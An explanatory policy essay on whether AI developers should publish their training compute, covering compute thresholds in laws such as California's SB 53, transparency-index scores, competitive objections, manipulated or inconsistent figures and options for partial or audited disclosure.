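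A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would aim the law at large AI developers instead of particular models. A covered company could not avoid its duties by keeping each training run under a limit. Outsiders could also check more easily which companies are covered, since listed companies report revenue and research spending in their accounts. However, this approach could miss capable models trained by small companies. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $220 million on R&D compute in the years that Denain and Wu examined, far below the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's proposal. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

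SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires the California Department of Technology to reconsider the law's definitions every year. One criterion is whether someone other than the developer can verify that the law covers a model or company. The $500 million revenue test largely meets that criterion for companies that publish accounts. The 10²⁶ FLOP test doesn't, and won't unless developers have to give their compute figures to someone who can check them.

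## The argument over publishing training compute

None of these laws requires developers to publish their training compute, so the public learns only what each company chooses to disclose. In December 2026, three researchers at Our World in Data argued that companies should have to publish the figure. Developers withhold it mainly because publishing it would help their competitors.

### What developers disclose

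*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an academic ranking that began in 2023. It scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information a company disclosed. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy.

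Nine of the 100 points concern compute. A developer gets one point for publishing the compute used in the final training run and another for publishing the total including experiments. The other seven cover training time, hardware, the company that provided the computing power, energy, carbon emissions, water, and how the developer divides its compute among teams. A point does not mean that the published figure is right.

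Part of the fall in the average may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. In 2024 every company supplied its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral. That may explain some of Mistral's 37-point drop. But Meta and OpenAI supplied reports in 2025 and still lost 29 and 14 points.

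AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is a clearer case of a company disclosing less. In 2024 it reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, along with its energy use and emissions. In 2025 it reported none of these, but its score of 66 points was among the three highest.

Developers of open-weight models averaged about 50 points and the other companies about 35, but scores varied widely among the open-weight developers. IBM and AI21 averaged 81, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which have far more influence on the field, averaged 30. A developer can release a model's parameters and still withhold the number of training tokens.

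Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's compute well even when its developer has a low overall score. DeepSeek published the parameters, tokens and chip-hours for V3. xAI, which tied for the lowest score, said enough about its chips for Epoch AI to make a high-precision estimate for Grok-3. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than xAI but left outsiders with much rougher compute estimates for their leading models.

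The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, rankings alone are unlikely to persuade them to publish compute figures.

### The case for publication

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler begin with promises of transparency from AI company leaders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the same month that "the public deserves to know what is going on". The researchers propose that companies start by disclosing training compute, because they already have the number and could publish it immediately, and because doing so would show what is driving progress.

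Companies know how much compute they used in training. Ritchie points out that they need the figure for regulatory reporting. The EU's documentation form asks for training compute and the method of measuring it, so a company that has completed the form has also chosen a method.

Ritchie stresses speed because companies can easily postpone other kinds of openness. Public reporting of security incidents takes time to set up, and tests for dangerous abilities are complicated to explain, so a company can keep saying it is working on them. A company already has its training compute figure on file and can publish it without such preparation. OpenAI published GPT-3's compute in 2020, and McCandlish disclosed Anthropic's upper limit in a social media post.

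To explain why the source of progress matters, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. People at the time could see that output was growing but not how far the growth would go. Growth from longer hours and more workers would eventually run out, whereas growth from better machines could continue much further. In AI, adding compute is like adding hours and workers, and gaining know-how is like building better machines. Compute has both physical limits and political ones, such as export controls and local opposition to data centres.

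That comparison treats compute and know-how as more separate than they are, because researchers need compute to test ideas. In the formula Tadepalli used, R&D compute contributes almost as much to better methods as researchers' labour does. A chip shortage would therefore also slow the growth of know-how. A forecaster would need to know how much compute goes into experiments as well as finished models.

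Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* had earlier made a similar request to machine learning researchers and engineers. It argued that consistent reporting would help separate the effects of scale from those of new methods, forecast new abilities, and give regulators something measurable to act on. Lawmakers have since adopted compute thresholds without requiring developers to report their compute publicly.

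Ritchie has also written about the environmental case for disclosure, which is that more computation generally takes more electricity. But FLOP alone are a poor guide to environmental harm. The AI21 model took nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3 but only about half as much electricity, 570 to 760 megawatt-hours. AI21 put the resulting emissions at 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Final training runs are also a small part of a company's energy use. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI suggest that these runs take a tenth of R&D compute and that R&D takes half of the total, which would make them only about 5% of the company's computing. A company's total electricity use and the sources of its power would be more useful for studying environmental effects.

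### What competitors would learn

A competitor that knows a model's training compute can compare it with the model's test scores and see how efficient the developer's methods are. Suppose a company needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a certain score and learns that Anthropic reached it with less than 10²⁶. The company then knows that a method at least three times as efficient exists, even though it doesn't know what the method is. It might spend more on looking for that method, or try to hire people who know it.

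OpenAI cited competition when it withheld GPT-4's compute in 2023. When its chief scientist, Pachocki, later published the company's loss curve, he wrote that it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Mowshowitz agrees that the disclosure put OpenAI at a real disadvantage. McCandlish made a similar judgement about Anthropic's compute.

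Neither company has yet applied this reasoning to an exact compute figure for a named model. Since Altman's interview, OpenAI has published its losses but no compute figures. Anthropic has published a loss curve, the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a snapshot of how it divides its compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the limit also appears in Kaplan's post on Anthropic's website, so it is an official statement and not just McCandlish's. Yet a month earlier, Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence because the evidence could help other developers.

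Keeping training compute secret probably hurts the public more than it hurts competitors. Rival developers train similar models and hire one another's staff, so they can estimate the figure better than an academic or a regulator without access to the records.

One company's disclosure can also prompt another's. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve 12 days after OpenAI published its own, and described this as "responding in kind". If every developer had to publish its training compute at the same time, none would be disadvantaged by going first. The most efficient developer would still give away more than the others, because its figure would reveal the largest lead.

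### Whether disclosure would speed up the race

Some researchers worry that disclosure could speed up AI development across the industry. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers report, among other things, what share of their internal inference compute goes to models they use for their own research. But they warn that competitors might learn about a new pretraining run well before release. A company that saw a rival move a lot of compute into automated AI research might also feel pressure to do the same.

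The risk is smaller for the figure Our World in Data wants, the training compute of a model already on sale, because that training run is over and the figure gives no warning of the next one. Publishing it could still encourage competitors if it showed that the developer had greatly increased its spending on training.

A low figure might instead encourage companies or governments that had thought they could not afford to compete. One commenter under backslashN's post concluded from Anthropic's statement that secret training projects would be easier than Plan A, a proposed international agreement, assumes. In that case, a pause in AI development under the agreement could not last as long. This is a problem for the plan, but keeping the number secret would have left the mistaken assumption uncorrected. Unless it could copy other developers' methods, a newcomer would also have to pay for experiments,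 which Anthropic's limit leaves out.

### Inconsistent and manipulated figures

Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's newsletter, objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways. He added that a FLOP on Nvidia's older A100 chip is not worth the same as one on its newer NVL72 systems. Our World in Data's own figures have this limitation, since they include integer operations for some older models and don't adjust for operations that may be more valuable than others.

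The effect of this inconsistency depends on what companies leave out. Including attention for DeepSeek-V3 or synthetic data for phi-4 changed each model's total by only about a quarter, whereas an outside estimate could be off by a factor of 30. Leaving out a large teacher model could change the total much more. Differences between chips mainly affect the time and cost of a run, which a developer could report separately.

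Shared tools would make compute figures more consistent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends accounting software that works with any manufacturer's chips and standard usage reports from cloud computing providers. A small developer could then use a public method instead of inventing its own.

Companies can also try to manage the numbers they publish. Larsen and colleagues raise this problem for pretraining loss, which developers could make look worse without weakening the model. They still consider loss harder to manipulate than a company's promise to make a convincing case that its model is safe, because loss is a concrete measurement. The same is true of training compute, although developers can still move work into categories that the counting rules exclude.

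Companies could have reasons to overstate or understate their training compute. A high figure might impress investors, as Musk's premature claim of a gigawatt might have. A low figure keeps a model below a legal threshold and makes its developer look efficient. But the thresholds already give companies a reason to underreport to regulators in private. If the figures were public, researchers could compare them with chip counts, spending and test scores, and would at least notice very large errors.

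### Whether capability matters more

Training compute matters less to most people than what the resulting model can do, and Anthropic has made a version of this argument. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks compute reflects the pace of the frontier less accurately than outsiders had expected. He thinks progress could speed up even without much larger training runs, because AI systems are taking over more of the research into better methods. Tenobrus, a commentator Mowshowitz quotes, considers loss a better basis than compute for slowing AI development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

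This is right for an evaluator deciding whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler do not dispute that capabilities matter.

But the claim that better methods now matter more than compute is itself about compute, so McCandlish had to disclose a limit on Claude's compute to support it. Readers can check his reasoning only as far as that limit allows, so developers who tell governments that compute is becoming a poor guide to progress give them a reason to ask for the figures.

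According to Radar Digital, the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss accelerated more in 2026 than measures of capability did, and researchers do not agree on why. One possible explanation is that OpenAI put much more compute into pretraining. Publishing figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning compute would show whether it did.

### Partial disclosure

A developer could give outsiders much of what they need without publishing an exact figure at release.

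| What the developer discloses | How capable is the model? | Where did its capability come from? | Is the figure true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure at release | Rough forecast | Fairly good split between compute and methods | Outsiders could catch large errors |
| Range for a named model | Rougher forecast | Usable split | Outsiders could catch only very large errors |
| Exact figure a year or two later | No help with a new model | Fairly good split for past models | Outsiders could catch large errors, but late |
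| Growth relative to an earlier model | Little help | Fairly good split for one developer's models | Outsiders could not easily check it |
| Figure for regulators or auditors only | Helps them prepare tests | The public learns only what they choose or are allowed to say | They could inspect the records |

Even a wide disclosed range would be a large improvement on present estimates. It would help the evaluator who found a hundredfold gain in effective compute between two models to estimate how much of that gain came from better methods. If the older model took 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer says the newer one took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, compute grew 5- to 20-fold, so better methods contributed a factor of 5 to 20. If the older model's compute is also uncertain by a factor of two either way, that range widens to between 2.5 and 40. With an outside estimate that could be 30 times too high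 or too low, the range was 0.33 to 300. Ranges that begin and end at legal thresholds would also show which laws apply to a model.

Publishing a training compute figure late would make it less useful to competitors, because the developer would probably have improved its methods by then. The figure would also be useless for preparing to test a new model, but researchers could still use it to check their estimates. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, those estimates run from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI published the true figure now, it would reveal little about its current models, and Epoch AI could find out whether its estimates from hardware or from benchmark scores are more reliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend a short delay before publishing details about how internal models relate to public ones, with auditors and regulators getting the information first.

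They also suggest that developers publish normalised summaries, which show changes without absolute amounts, and note that Anthropic already tracks its "raw compute scaleup". If Anthropic reported that a new model took 2.5 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an assessor could separate the effect of compute from that of methods without knowing either total. But competitors who learned the confirmed total for any model on the scale could calculate all the others. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would already put the new model at about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

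The percentages of compute a company devotes to different activities can show how its priorities are changing. Anthropic published its compute allocation in September 2026 and said it would expect the numbers to shift if companies agreed to slow down. Such percentages, combined with outside estimates of total capacity, could help explain why Anthropic's progress accelerated. Its capacity grew almost sixfold during 2025. If R&D's share had stayed the same, R&D compute would also have grown almost sixfold, but if the share had fallen from 60% to 40%, the growth would have been less than fourfold. Lifland argues that auditors need to verify these allocations to enforce almost any slowdown, even one that only delays the internal use of new models. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden work on computers nobody was monitoring.

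Charnock and colleagues propose that developers share the most sensitive details, such as chip-hours they cannot safely summarise, only with a regulator or an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. This offers the best chance of finding out whether a figure is true. The auditor can also report a conclusion without revealing the number behind it, though readers then have to trust the auditor's judgement. METR did this when it reported that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

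The EU's AI Office can request compute records from developers on its own initiative. The Commission already has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and it could add a range for each model's training compute. Confidentiality rules might prevent this, and the AI Office would have to check the figures first. But if the Commission did publish the ranges, the public would have usable estimates for the models that matter most, from a source other than their developers.
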